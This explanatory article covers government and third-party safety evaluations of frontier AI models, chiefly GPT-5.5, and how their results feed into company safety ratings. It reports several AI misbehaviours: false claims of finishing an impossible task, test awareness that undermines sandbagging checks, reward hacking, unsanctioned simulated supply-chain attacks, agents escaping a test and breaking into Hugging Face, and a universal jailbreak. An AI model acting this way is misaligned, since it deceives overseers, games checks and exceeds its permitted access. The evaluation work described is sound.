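# Government safety evaluations of frontier AI models and their use in rating AI companies

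## What developers' reports, government evaluations and provider ratings are

A government safety evaluation is a test of an AI model that a public body designs and runs, usually to learn whether the model could help someone mount a cyberattack or make a weapon, or whether it acts in ways its users never asked for. These evaluations cover frontier models, which are general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability available at the time. The companies that build them, here called developers, also run their own safety tests and publish the results, and outside groups grade the developers on how responsibly they work. For example, both OpenAI and government evaluators have tested GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released in April 2026, and outside groups have graded OpenAI.

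OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), dated 23 April, describes the company's tests in about forty pages and classes the model as High, but not Critical, in cybersecurity on OpenAI's own scale. Two public bodies had tested the model before release. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) called it one of the strongest models it had tested on cyber tasks, and the second to complete one of its simulated multi-step attacks. According to OpenAI, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found that GPT-5.5 beat earlier GPT models on a set of hacking exercises but brought no broad increase in biological capabilities that matter for national security. In July, the *AI Safety Index* (2026), published by the nonprofit Future of Life Institute, gave OpenAI a C, or 2.28 on the American grade-point scale, where an A is worth 4.0.

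A system card, which some developers call a model card, is a developer self-report, meaning a developer's own account of its safety tests. Developers usually publish it with the model. These reports cover much more than weapons and hacking. For example, OpenAI also measured how often GPT-5.5 accidentally deletes a user's work, how well it answers medical questions and how often it gets facts wrong.

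A government body, rather than the developer, designs and runs a government evaluation, but the results may still appear in the developer's own report. AISI published its own post on GPT-5.5, and OpenAI summarised findings from both AISI and CAISI in the card. Tests run before a model's public release, as these were, are called pre-deployment evaluations.

A third-party evaluation falls between a developer's self-report and a government evaluation. An outside organisation that is not a public body carries it out, often for a fee from the developer. Three such organisations appear in the GPT-5.5 card: SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks; Irregular, a security company; and Apollo Research, which studies deception by AI systems. Their methods are independent because they bring their own tests, as a government does. They are less independent in other respects because the developer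 chooses whom to invite and can limit their access or do without them, as the Associated Press noted in *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting to the White House* (2026).

A provider rating is a grade or score that compares AI companies ("provider" is the raters' usual word for the developer). The Future of Life Institute (2026) says its index is meant to make safety practices visible and comparable, so that companies face reputational pressure. Raters mostly gather what others have published, including system cards, rather than test models themselves, and they sometimes send the companies a questionnaire. A reader may therefore see the result of a single AISI test in AISI's own post, in the developer's card and in the evidence behind a company's grade.

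### Capability, safeguards and behaviour

A capability evaluation measures what a model can do. AISI built a simulated corporate network and had GPT-5.5 attempt a 32-step attack on it, which the institute estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. The model completed the attack in one of ten attempts. Evaluators want to see the best a model can do in such tests, so they often use a reduced-refusal version, in which the developer has weakened or removed the model's tendency to decline dangerous requests. They also work on elicitation, which means providing the tools, prompts, time and computing power that bring out a model's full ability. AISI gave the model up to 100 million tokens (the word fragments a model reads and writes), and performance was still rising near that limit, so the one-in-ten success rate is better read as a minimum. However, the simulated network had no active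 defenders, and AISI concluded only that the result may indicate an ability to attack small, poorly protected company networks to which the attacker already has access.

Safeguards are the measures that stop a model from giving harmful help, such as trained refusals, filters and monitoring. A safeguard evaluation is an attempt to get past them. Evaluators need to test the protections that the public will meet, so a reduced-refusal version would be useless. In six hours, AISI's experts found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5's protections against cyber misuse, meaning a single technique that drew forbidden answers to every malicious cyber query OpenAI had supplied. OpenAI then changed its safeguards several times, but AISI could not confirm that the final safeguards worked because the version it received had a configuration fault.

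The remaining kind is the behaviour evaluation, also called a propensity evaluation, which tests what a model tends to do when it is free to choose. Apollo Research gave GPT-5.5 a programming task that has no solution. The model falsely reported that it had completed the task in 29% of samples, compared with 7% for GPT-5.4. Governments also run such tests. AISI reported in September 2026 that, in simulations, GPT-6 Astra made unsanctioned attacks on software supply chains more often than OpenAI's earlier models. OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 has a section on AISI's tests of alignment, meaning whether the model acts as its developer and users intend.

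Keeping the three apart matters because a high score is worrying on a hacking test but reassuring on a test of refusals. A low capability score may mean that the model lacks the skill, or only that it refused to answer. SecureBio could conclude little from one of its biology tests because GPT-5.5 refused so often. A model may also sandbag, which means deliberately doing badly on a test. Apollo found no sandbagging by GPT-5.5 on tasks designed to detect it, the first time it could report this of an OpenAI model. But on one of those tests, in 52% of the samples where a low score would have been to the model's advantage, its written reasoning showed at least moderate awareness that it was being evaluated. A model that recognises a test may behave better than it otherwise would, which weakens the result as evidence that GPT-5.5 does not sandbag.

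### From a finding about a model to a finding about a company

GPT-5.5 can sometimes take over a simulated network, but that alone does not count for or against OpenAI. A capable model controlled by a careful company may be less dangerous than a middling one that anyone can use without supervision, so the company should be judged on its response. OpenAI restricted large-scale automated searches for software flaws to users in an access programme that checks identities. Rating OpenAI involves judging whether that restriction was enough, which a hacking score does not measure.

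The jailbreak is harder to classify because it counts both for and against the company. A skilled team got past the safeguards, in the form AISI first tested, in less than a working day. But the company had let a government team attack its product and then published the result. A rater who simply counted bad findings would reward a competitor that invited no outside testers and so had no such finding against it.

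Evaluators also often test a checkpoint, a version of the model saved during training, which may differ from the version that is released. Between 2 and 9 April, SecureBio tested two checkpoints that differ slightly from the released GPT-5.5, and it planned to repeat its tests on the released model. OpenAI treats most results for GPT-5.5 as good proxies for GPT-5.5 Pro, the same model with more computing power per answer, and retested Pro only where it thought the difference might matter. These are sensible ways to save effort, but each result describes the version tested, and applying it to everything a company makes requires further argument.

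Much of what a company does cannot be discovered by testing its models. For example, the Future of Life Institute recommends that OpenAI end its leadership's power to override the Safety Advisory Group, the internal body that judges whether safeguards are sufficient. Testing GPT-5.5 would not have revealed that power. The index collects evidence about every company on 37 items, called indicators. Only four are scores on safety benchmarks, and most of the others concern conduct, such as whistleblower protection and lobbying.

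A company's grade also cannot be used to infer the safety of a particular model. The eWeek article *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) points out that the grades do not certify how safely any individual model performs. A buyer who wants to know whether GPT-5.5 suits a hospital therefore learns little from OpenAI's C grade.

### Why outsiders test at all

A developer that reports on its own model chooses the tests, decides what to disclose and gains from a good result. This can skew the report even if everyone involved is honest, because people with a stake in the result make many small decisions. The GPT-5.5 card reflects several such decisions.

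OpenAI itself chose the threshold for concern in one of its biology tests. The test showed the model five candidate proteins, exactly one of which binds to a given target, and OpenAI proposed 50% correct answers as the level for concern. The company says it set the threshold this high because errors compound over the steps of an experiment, which may be sound reasoning. GPT-5.5 scored 0.4%, which looks very reassuring but is far below the 20% expected from picking one protein at random. The test's set-up may explain part of the low score, because OpenAI had not told the model that only one protein was correct.

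Developers also interpret their own poor results. On OpenAI's benchmark of difficult conversations, the score for avoiding hateful content fell from 0.943 for GPT-5.4 to 0.868 for GPT-5.5. In a footnote, OpenAI attributes the drop to translation requests, which do not break its rules. That is quite plausible, but readers cannot check it without the conversations. OpenAI also ran only 34 of the 40 challenges in a public hacking benchmark, citing infrastructure problems, and dropped two image tests, saying that other tests cover the same harms. In the passage on AI self-improvement, the sentence ruling out High capability refers to GPT-5.4 Thinking, the previous model. This is probably left over from the earlier card, and an outside reviewer would probably have caught it.

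The card is still useful. OpenAI published the jailbreak and the 29%, and it concedes that GPT-5.5 appears slightly more misaligned than its predecessor in most of the categories it measured on internal coding work, though without severe cases. The card also contains evidence that no outsider could assemble. One test uses 41 real bugs from OpenAI's own research, each of which had taken up hours or days of experienced staff's time. Another replays the work of coding agents inside the company.

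Outside testing removes the need to take the developer's choices on trust. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) opens with the principle that faith in institutions is no substitute for evidence that others can verify. Outsiders can also keep their questions secret. In FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*, Max Fenkell of the data company Scale AI argues that governments need their own tests because models learn the widely circulated ones, and a model trained on the questions will score above its real ability. Scale and CAISI, the US centre, together built the benchmark, which has 600 questions on chemistry with both harmless and harmful uses. Governments have a further advantage in weapons and intelligence, where they employ people who know what an attacker lacks. CAISI drew on other parts of the US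 government to judge whether GPT-5.5 could assist biology experts in scenarios that bear on national security.

### The public bodies

The UK government founded the AI Safety Institute in November 2023 and renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025 to mark a stronger focus on crime and national security. It is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. Its task is to find out what advanced models can do and how well their safeguards hold, and to develop better ways of measuring both. By February 2024 it had begun testing models before release. It has no legal power to demand access to models, and describes its work with Anthropic and OpenAI as voluntary collaboration.

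Its American counterpart has had three names. It began under President Biden as the US AI Safety Institute, within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an agency of the Commerce Department. On 3 June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that it would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Carvao (2025), writing the next day, saw a shift in emphasis from safety to secure innovation. In the autumn of 2026, after President Trump began calling AI "super intelligence", the centre became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) uses the new name on 12 October. The evaluation of GPT-5.5 dates from before this change and carries the name CAISI.

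The centre's duties changed little when it was renamed. NIST's page *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists voluntary agreements with developers and unclassified evaluations of risks to national security, above all in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. The U.S. Department of Commerce used nearly the same words in 2025. The centre also compares American systems with those of adversaries, looks for hidden malicious behaviour in foreign models, and represents US interests against what NIST calls burdensome regulation abroad. It cannot compel a developer to hand over a model or hold back a release. Commerce, its parent department, has stronger powers. In June 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute, the department used an export-control directive to order the suspension of Fable 5, an Anthropic model, within days of its release.

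A government evaluator does not profit from a model's sales, but it has interests of its own. A centre charged with promoting American technology has some reason to judge foreign models unfavourably. That is a reason to read its methods closely, though it does not prove that its results are biased. Two former officials told the Associated Press in November 2026 that the centre's staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office, and critics feared that findings might be softened to benefit the industry. The centre is more plainly constrained by its budget of $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British institute's.

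These institutes and their equivalents elsewhere meet in the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which started in 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. Members compare methods, run joint tests and work out common practice, most recently in Seoul in July 2026. The network has no authority over companies or its own members.

Unlike the others, the EU AI Office is a regulator. It is part of the European Commission and supervises compliance with the EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. From August 2026, the Act lets the Commission enforce those rules by demanding documents from developers, evaluating models itself and imposing fines.

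## What access the government evaluator gets and who may publish the result

AISI and CAISI can test an unreleased model only if the developer gives them access, and the developer's terms limit what the test can show. To interpret an outside evaluation, readers need to know which checkpoint the evaluators tested, whether its safeguards were on, whether the evaluators could read the model's reasoning, how long they had, and how heavily they could use the model. Readers also need to know who paid the evaluators and who approved the published text.

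The evidence behind the Summer 2026 AI Safety Index answers many of these questions for four large developers. The Future of Life Institute surveyed companies about external testing and set their replies beside their system card disclosures. The replies are self-reported, and several survey questions cover only the most generous terms given to any outside tester. For instance, OpenAI reports more than two weeks of access, but it is unclear whether AISI, CAISI or a private organisation had the model for that long.

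### Which version, and with which safeguards

Evaluators who start early may get a checkpoint that later training changes. Their results will understate the final model's capabilities if that training adds skills, and its safeguards if it strengthens refusals. OpenAI gave outside testers both early checkpoints of GPT-5.5 and the final launch candidates, so they could check whether early results still held. AISI tested a pre-release checkpoint of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 for hacking skills and an unreleased checkpoint for behaviour that might point to misalignment, and either may differ from the model that customers use.

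Developers' own tests can also miss changes made before release. Google DeepMind told the Future of Life Institute that it made very minor changes to Gemini 3.1 Pro after the final round of safety tests and did not mention them in the model card. Anthropic and Meta said they had released the version they tested. The institute's index prints Google's reply again under OpenAI's name, apparently by mistake, so OpenAI's answer is unknown.

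The survey uses a five-level scale for safeguards. At level 1, evaluators use the same filtered service as ordinary customers. At level 2, the developer switches off the filters around the model. At level 3, evaluators get either a version that refuses fewer requests or a base model, which has had no training to refuse, and the filters are again off. At level 4, they can fine-tune (retrain) the model, and at level 5, they can read and change its weights (the numbers it learned in training) or its internal activity. OpenAI and Meta reported level 3, and Google DeepMind reported level 2.

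Even with its filters off, a model keeps the refusals it learned in training. Google's testers may therefore have been unable to tell whether Gemini lacked the ability to help with a dangerous task or was refusing to. Testers with the access that OpenAI and Meta describe should have had this problem less often.

None of the four developers reported letting outsiders retrain a model before release, although a thief who stole the weights could do so, and anyone can retrain an open-weight model. Before OpenAI released its open-weight gpt-oss models, it retrained them itself to estimate the worst that an attacker could achieve, and asked outsiders to review the work. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) explains that few organisations outside the major developers have the equipment and skills to run such experiments. The reviewers' advice changed the final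 retraining process, but reviewers who see only the developer's experiments are less likely to discover a danger that the developer never looked for.

Inside information can make a test of safeguards more demanding. OpenAI showed AISI prototype safeguards, the design of its monitoring system, its policy on biological content and its monitoring models' reasoning. With that help, AISI could find weaknesses faster than an ordinary attacker, but a jailbreak found this way is still real. If AISI had found nothing despite the help, the result would have been more reassuring than the same result from a tester with only public information.

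Deeper access also creates risks. OpenAI requires strict security from testers who receive its reduced-refusal models. In 2026, a misconfigured test environment let models reach the public internet during external cyber evaluations, and OpenAI announced a review of its own approach.

### Whether evaluators can read the reasoning

Many current models write out their reasoning, or chain of thought, before they answer. Apollo Research's sandbagging tests of GPT-5.5 show why evaluators want to see it. According to OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026), the model scored 100% on two versions of one test and 99.6% on another, even though it had been given reason to think that high scores might block its release. An evaluator who saw only the answers would have had little cause for doubt. Apollo could also read the reasoning, and it found the signs of test awareness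 mentioned earlier only there. It found none in comparison samples without the incentive to do badly.

Records of a model's actions also matter in capability tests. METR, a nonprofit that measures the length of tasks AI models can complete, first estimated that GPT-5.4 could handle tasks that take a person about 13 hours. Its staff then read the records and found that some successes came from reward hacking, in which the model exploited a flaw in the task or the scoring. Without those successes, the estimate fell to about 6 hours.

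OpenAI says it shares the chain of thought with evaluators who require it. Anthropic gave AISI full access for its behaviour tests, which AISI ran both with and without reasoning. The index does not specify whether Google DeepMind or Meta gave evaluators access to the chain of thought. Evaluators without it have to infer a model's motives from its actions alone. Written reasoning may still leave out what actually drove an answer, so reasoning that shows no sign of a problem does not rule one out.

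### Time and usage limits

OpenAI and Google DeepMind both reported that the longest continuous access any outside evaluator had was more than two weeks and no more than three. Other evaluators may have had much less.

A short test weakens a reassuring result far more than an alarming one. AISI found its jailbreak of GPT-5.5 in only six hours, and more testing would not have invalidated that finding. But if a team finds nothing in two weeks, an attacker with six months may still succeed. Short access also favours automated tests over studies with human volunteers, which take time to organise. Evaluators' own capacity can also limit testing. METR had early access to GPT-5.5 but chose not to evaluate it directly, partly for lack of staff time.

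External tests can inform a company's decision to deploy a model internally only if they finish before that deployment. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that outside testers finished after it had deployed the model broadly inside the company, while Meta said its outside testers finished beforehand. OpenAI regards internal use as a risk once a model is highly capable at hacking, because such a model might be able to copy itself out of the company's systems or sabotage research.

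Usage limits can lower a model's capability scores. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta gave evaluators higher quotas than ordinary customers but still capped their use, for example by limiting requests per minute or tokens per day. In AISI's simulated network attacks, raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%, so a cap near 10 million would have hidden much of that gain. OpenAI agrees that a score still rising at the limit is only a lower bound. It recommends also reporting the expected cost of each success, since a model that succeeds once in ten attempts may be quite dangerous if attempts are cheap.

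Evaluators also need to know whether the developer keeps a record of their questions. A developer that stores them could later train a model on them, deliberately or by accident, and spoil the test. Google DeepMind says it does not log or retain what outside evaluators enter or receive, though some evaluators agree to share it. OpenAI offers not to retain this data if the evaluator asks and it is technically feasible.

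### Who pays and who approves the text

OpenAI reports no financial ties to CAISI, AISI or METR. For Irregular, Apollo and SecureBio, it reports only that it has no governance ties, meaning that neither organisation has a role in running the other. OpenAI offers to pay all its outside assessors, though some decline, and says that no payment depends on the results. It also gives assessors free credits for using its models, which it does not regard as a financial incentive. Google DeepMind also pays its testers and says that their conclusions do not affect payment.

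An evaluation firm that hopes for another contract has a reason to avoid embarrassing its client, even though payment does not itself change a measurement. Public funding removes that reason for AISI and CAISI, but neither is fully independent, because each still needs the developer's goodwill to get access to the next model. For a government body, this dependence on access is probably a more serious problem than how it is funded.

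OpenAI keeps the most control over publication. Evaluators may publish tests of a released model without OpenAI's approval, but they need approval to publish findings from before its release. OpenAI has the final say over what goes in its system card, although it sends summaries to the evaluators so that they can check the facts. OpenAI says that METR, AISI and SecureBio have all published their own accounts after a review, and METR stated that the review had not changed its conclusions or tone.

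Contract extracts that OpenAI published in 2025 show how the restriction works for private assessors. They must submit a publication for written approval, and the results of testing a non-public model count as OpenAI's confidential information. Non-public models include versions and snapshots that the company has not released by the proposed publication date. On a plain reading, results from an unreleased early checkpoint can therefore stay confidential after the finished model goes on sale. Under one extract, confidentiality ends after two years, except for trade secrets. These are illustrative terms for third parties, and the agreements with governments may differ.

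The need for approval makes it hard to interpret a system card with no findings unfavorable to the developer. The evaluators may have found nothing, the company may have omitted something, or the evaluators may have preferred not to publish, as CAISI and AISI sometimes do. An unfavorable finding that does appear is fairly credible, because the developer had a strong reason to leave it out.

### What four developers reported

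The table gives the answers for each company's main model at the time. "Not specified" means the index records no answer, not that the company refused access.

| | OpenAI, GPT-5.5 | Anthropic, Claude Opus 4.7 | Google DeepMind, Gemini 3.1 Pro | Meta, Muse Spark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government testers named | CAISI and AISI | AISI | None | None |
| Version tested | Early checkpoints and final launch candidates | Pre-release checkpoint (hacking); unreleased checkpoint (behaviour) | Not specified | Not specified |
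| Highest level of access | Reduced-refusal or base model, no filters | Not specified | Filters off | Reduced-refusal or base model, no filters |
| Model's reasoning | Shared with evaluators who require it | Full access for AISI's behaviour tests | Not specified | Not specified |
| Longest continuous access | Over two weeks, up to three | Not specified | Over two weeks, up to three | Not specified |
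| Usage limits | Above public limits, but capped | Not specified | Above public limits, but capped | Above public limits, but capped |
| Payment | No financial ties to CAISI, AISI or METR; offers pay to all assessors | Not specified | Pays testers, whatever they conclude | Not specified |
| Publication of pre-release findings | Prior approval; OpenAI decides what its card prints | Evaluators may publish after company review and possible redaction; Anthropic also wrote a summary | Google writes a summary and has the final say | Not specified |

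Meta and Google DeepMind used several private testers. Both used Apollo, and Meta also used Irregular and SecureBio. The survey gave companies the option of reporting a commitment to reprint an independent report in full, but none of the four companies reported one.

The gaps for Anthropic make it harder to compare AISI's results on Claude with its results on GPT-5.5. If AISI had three weeks with one model and three days with the other, the difference in access could explain a difference in scores. US state law may not fill these gaps. California's SB 53 requires large developers, when they deploy a new frontier model, to summarise how far third-party evaluators were involved, and New York's RAISE Act contains a similar rule. As the Future of Life Institute describes them, neither rule specifically requires developers to disclose the length of access or the usage limits.

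### Access by agreement in the United States and Britain

CAISI obtains models through agreements with five American developers. It signed new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026, and had already renegotiated its earlier ones with OpenAI and Anthropic to fit the Trump administration's priorities. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, the centre had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on advanced models that were still unreleased. NIST did not say how many of the evaluations took place before a model's release.

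The agreements cover tests before and after release, and developers frequently supply model versions with reduced or removed safeguards. Staff from other parts of government may take part, and testing can take place in classified settings. A private evaluator would struggle to get the same access. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, sees outside assessment as particularly helpful in classified areas, where a developer may lack the necessary data or expertise.

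But NIST's announcement leaves most of the checklist unanswered, with no minimum period of access, no usage limits and no rule on who approves a publication. Later US arrangements don't help much either. *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that in August the White House completed a voluntary framework for testing hacking capabilities. The White House had still not published the text in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

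AISI also relies on voluntary agreements. Unlike CAISI, it depends most on foreign developers, and events in 2026 showed this to be a weakness. In September, press reports claimed that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from British testers until the United States had reviewed them. In a letter published that month, AISI said that, according to Anthropic, no organisation outside the United States had access to the company's Mythos 5.1 model. On 11 October the Telegraph reported that Washington had reversed its request, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026).

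British ministers never confirmed that the institute had lost access more widely. In October the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said it was testing the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* also quotes him acknowledging that a country relying on someone else's technology must be realistic about how permanent any arrangement is. Even a willing developer can therefore fail to provide access, because its own government may object. A missing AISI result for a model released that autumn would be weak evidence of the developer's attitude to testing.

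### Access by law in the European Union and China

The EU can evaluate models covered by its AI Act without the developer's consent. Under Article 91, the European Commission can demand documents and other information from developers of general-purpose models. Under Article 92, it can evaluate a model if that information is insufficient, or to investigate a risk large enough to affect the whole Union, such as after an alert from the Act's scientific panel. According to the Commission's *Article 92* page, it may appoint independent experts and request access through an API (the interface through which software uses a model) or other technical means, including source code.

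Digital Watch's *European Commission consultation closes on draft AI Act procedure rules* says that, under a draft of the detailed rules, the Commission could specify access to a model's weights and to the computers that host it. This corresponds to the highest level of access in the survey. The regulation that the Commission later adopted cites the power to request APIs, source code and other technical means.

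Developers that refuse access face fines, as Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* explains. These can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, according to Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. The Commission can also act on what it finds. Its spokesman Thomas Regnier said on 11 September that the Commission could require developers to reduce risks and, in extreme cases, restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, notes that the Commission had not previously mentioned a possible recall in connection with specific incidents.

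So far the Commission is publicly known to have used only its power to request information. It sent its first requests on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, or on 29 August, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. Some requests concerned safety, security, independent evaluations and monitoring after release. Others went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data. If the replies are inadequate, the AI Office can move to an evaluation under Article 92. It is doubtful that the Office can do many evaluations, because its evaluation unit had 36 staff just before the powers took effect, according to Stan's *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026). The Office has since appointed a lead scientific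 adviser to support testing.

The EU's power to evaluate models before release is less clear. Stan writes that the Commission can do so, but the Act generally exempts research, testing and development before a product reaches the market, except for tests in real-world conditions. This became a practical dispute after OpenAI's agents escaped a test in July and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack*, experts doubted that the Act applied to the incident, while a Commission official argued that it could apply if an escaped model affected the EU market. By October the Commission had asked OpenAI and Anthropic for information but had not found a breach or imposed a penalty. If the narrower reading of the Act is right, the EU may have no firm right to access a model before release, when AISI and CAISI do much of their most useful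 work.

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice partly fills this gap by placing duties on developers. Companies can sign it to help show that they comply with the Act. Those that sign must give qualified outside evaluators adequate access, time and computing power. Access can include the model's reasoning, its internal activity and the version with the fewest safeguards. Signatories must not store or analyse the evaluators' test data without permission. However, they still choose which evaluators to invite, and they don't need any if they show that the model is as safe as one already assessed or if they can't find suitable evaluators after reasonable efforts.

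China's main legal requirement comes from the Interim Measures for generative AI services, in force since August 2023. Before opening a service to the public, a company must carry out a security assessment and file its algorithm with the authorities if the service could shape public opinion or mobilise people. Regulators may also inspect a service and require the company to explain its training data and algorithms. Filing is routine, and the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, has published lists of hundreds of services that have completed it.

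Still, a completed filing is not equivalent to an AISI evaluation. The company can do the security assessment itself or hire someone else to, and the accompanying technical standard deals mainly with forbidden or harmful content. A model could therefore pass without anyone outside the company testing whether it helps with a cyberattack or a biological weapon. Z.ai, the only Chinese developer to answer the Future of Life Institute's survey, said it had commissioned no independent tests of dangerous capabilities before releasing its model.

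## Which models governments test and which findings they release

Developers decide whether AISI and CAISI can test an unreleased model, but the institutes' own governments set their priorities, appoint their directors, fund them and can stop them from publishing. An evaluator may therefore be independent of OpenAI and still not be free to publish its findings about OpenAI's models. This dependence is clearest in the US record for 2025 and 2026, because the White House intervened repeatedly and CAISI published few enough reports to count.

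### How governments choose models and risks

In July 2025 the Trump administration's AI Action Plan directed CAISI to examine frontier models from China for censorship and for agreement with Chinese Communist Party talking points, and to publish the results where appropriate. The Commerce Department had already told the centre to help ensure American dominance of international AI standards, according to ETCentric's *Safety Institute Is Now Center for AI Standards and Innovation*.

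On 30 September 2025 CAISI published a comparison of three models from DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, with four American ones. MeriTalk reported that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick presented it as an evaluation of "American vs. adversary AI". In one test, the DeepSeek models repeated inaccurate or misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives four times as often as the American ones (NIST, 2025). NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking*, published that December, describes a larger version of that test on a model from Moonshot AI, another Chinese developer.

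A company choosing a model may well want to know these results. But the test could hardly embarrass an American developer, and CAISI's published findings include no equivalent test for narratives that the US government favours. The centre also collected commercial information, which matters more to economic competition than to safety. It compared downloads of Kimi K2 Thinking with those of rival models, and its full assessment of GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, gives the company's revenue and market value (NIST, 2026).

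By July 2026 censorship no longer featured in CAISI's main findings. Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee that deals with the Chinese Communist Party, asked Lutnick on 13 August whether the centre would test for propaganda again. In his letter (House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats, 2026), he cited reports that CAISI had stopped releasing such results. The July report on Moonshot's Kimi K3 was narrow partly because the way the model was hosted limited which tests the evaluators could run. Hosting does not explain the change for GLM-5.2, which anyone could download.

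### Leadership and budget

In April 2026 the White House removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, four days after he became head of CAISI, according to a Washington Post report of 24 April. Transformer's July article *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* attributes the removal partly to the administration's hostility towards Anthropic. Concern about a former employee judging Anthropic's models would be reasonable, but the government could have resolved it before appointing Burns. If Transformer is right, the administration's hostility towards a developer affected its choice of who runs the office that tests that developer's models.

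Burns's successor, Chris Fall, resigned after three months, according to *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months* (Stanciuc, 21 July 2026). Khanna's letter refers to reports that the White House had forced him out too. Arvind Raman, the director of NIST, became acting head while keeping his own job. In November the centre still had no permanent leader, according to the Associated Press report on its ties to the White House, published by ABC News as *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026).

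Transformer concluded that CAISI's test results also had little effect on the government's biggest decision about a model that year, the Commerce Department's order in June to suspend Fable 5. CAISI seems to have tested Anthropic's technology only days before the order, but Transformer attributed the decision to a struggle among presidential advisers, cabinet members and business leaders. Raters should therefore not treat the suspension as evidence that government testers had found Fable 5 too dangerous to release.

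In 2026 CAISI had about $15 million available, made up of its annual $10 million and half of a two-year, $10 million loan from a federal technology fund. According to Transformer, Britain's AISI has almost six times as much funding and more than three times as many staff. The Associated Press gives a funding ratio of eight to one, apparently because it leaves out the loan. Both ratios suggest an AISI budget of roughly $80 million to $90 million.

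A bill before the House, the AI Security and Innovation Act, would raise CAISI's funding to $20 million and write its duties into law, which would make it harder for a president to sideline the centre. A draft bill, the Great American AI Act, would authorise $100 million. OpenAI, whose models CAISI tests, has urged policymakers to give the centre more money and support.

### The June stop and the July reports

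In May 2026 the Commerce Department removed a section of its website about the testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI, without explaining why. In June, according to Transformer, the administration stopped CAISI from publishing assessments of models. Khanna repeated this claim in his letter and asked Lutnick to justify the ban by 1 September. His sources were Transformer and a Wall Street Journal article, so the letter does not independently confirm the claim.

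If there was a ban, it did not cover every report. NIST published *CAISI Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) on 17 July and *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint report with the British institute, on 23 July. It updated the joint report on 12 August. Both reports concern Chinese models, so the administration may have banned only reports on American models, or it may have made exceptions for these two.

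In November the Associated Press reported that the centre had stopped publishing its research, which is slightly too broad, and that members of Congress had begun asking why in August. Under its new name, CAISSI, the centre has issued guidance on handling incidents during the training and testing of AI systems, according to NIST. On 28 October Scale AI published the chemistry benchmark it had built with the centre, FedScoop reported. The centre has continued to publish general guidance and to work on tests, but no later assessment of a particular model is publicly known, and those assessments are the greater loss for anyone rating companies.

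### Executive Order 14409 and the White House framework

In June 2026 President Trump issued Executive Order 14409, which gives the national security agencies a central role in testing. They are to build a classified set of tests for advanced hacking ability. A model that reaches the classified threshold becomes a "covered frontier model". The government then asks participating developers for access to the model for up to 30 days before they release it to "trusted partners", a group meant to include companies that run critical infrastructure. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which gathers electronic intelligence, sets the threshold and decides which models reach it.

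Outsiders cannot check these decisions because they cannot see the tests or the threshold. The Federation of American Scientists objects that no outside experts can catch the NSA's errors. It proposes that federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, assess the standards, while government agencies keep the final decision. These centres would not depend on money from the developers whose models they assessed. But they already work under contract for the Defense Department, which would also choose the assessors, so they would probably be better at catching technical errors than at resisting political pressure.

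The federation also wants NIST to publish criteria for choosing trusted partners, because the order contains none. The lack of criteria matters when comparing developers as well as their customers. If one developer gives early access to a bank and another to a power company, outsiders cannot tell whether both followed the same rule.

CBS News (2026) reported that the White House had still not published its voluntary testing framework by 10 September. Raters therefore could not know what a company agreed to when it joined, or judge whether it did what it had agreed to do.

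On 4 October Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate the government's dealings with AI companies and keep America ahead in the field. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it with three other officials, and it answers directly to Trump and his chief of staff, according to Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force*. On 12 October Reuters reported that officials from the testing centre were to move to the White House. This would be a closer tie than the informal reporting that the Associated Press described in November.

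Some people argue that working more closely with the president could make the centre more prominent and perhaps bring it more money. That is plausible, given how little influence the centre had over the decision on Fable 5. But it would also bring the people who write up the findings closer to officials whose stated aim is American leadership in AI.

### Counting CAISI's reports

Since taking the name CAISI in June 2025, the centre has published at least five reports on particular models. All five are about Chinese developers' models. One covers three DeepSeek models (September 2025), and the others cover Kimi K2 Thinking (December 2025), DeepSeek V4 Pro (tested in April 2026), GLM-5.2 (July 2026) and Kimi K3 (July 2026). NIST's list of evaluation news is not enough to check this count, because the version from mid-August 2026 omits three of the five.

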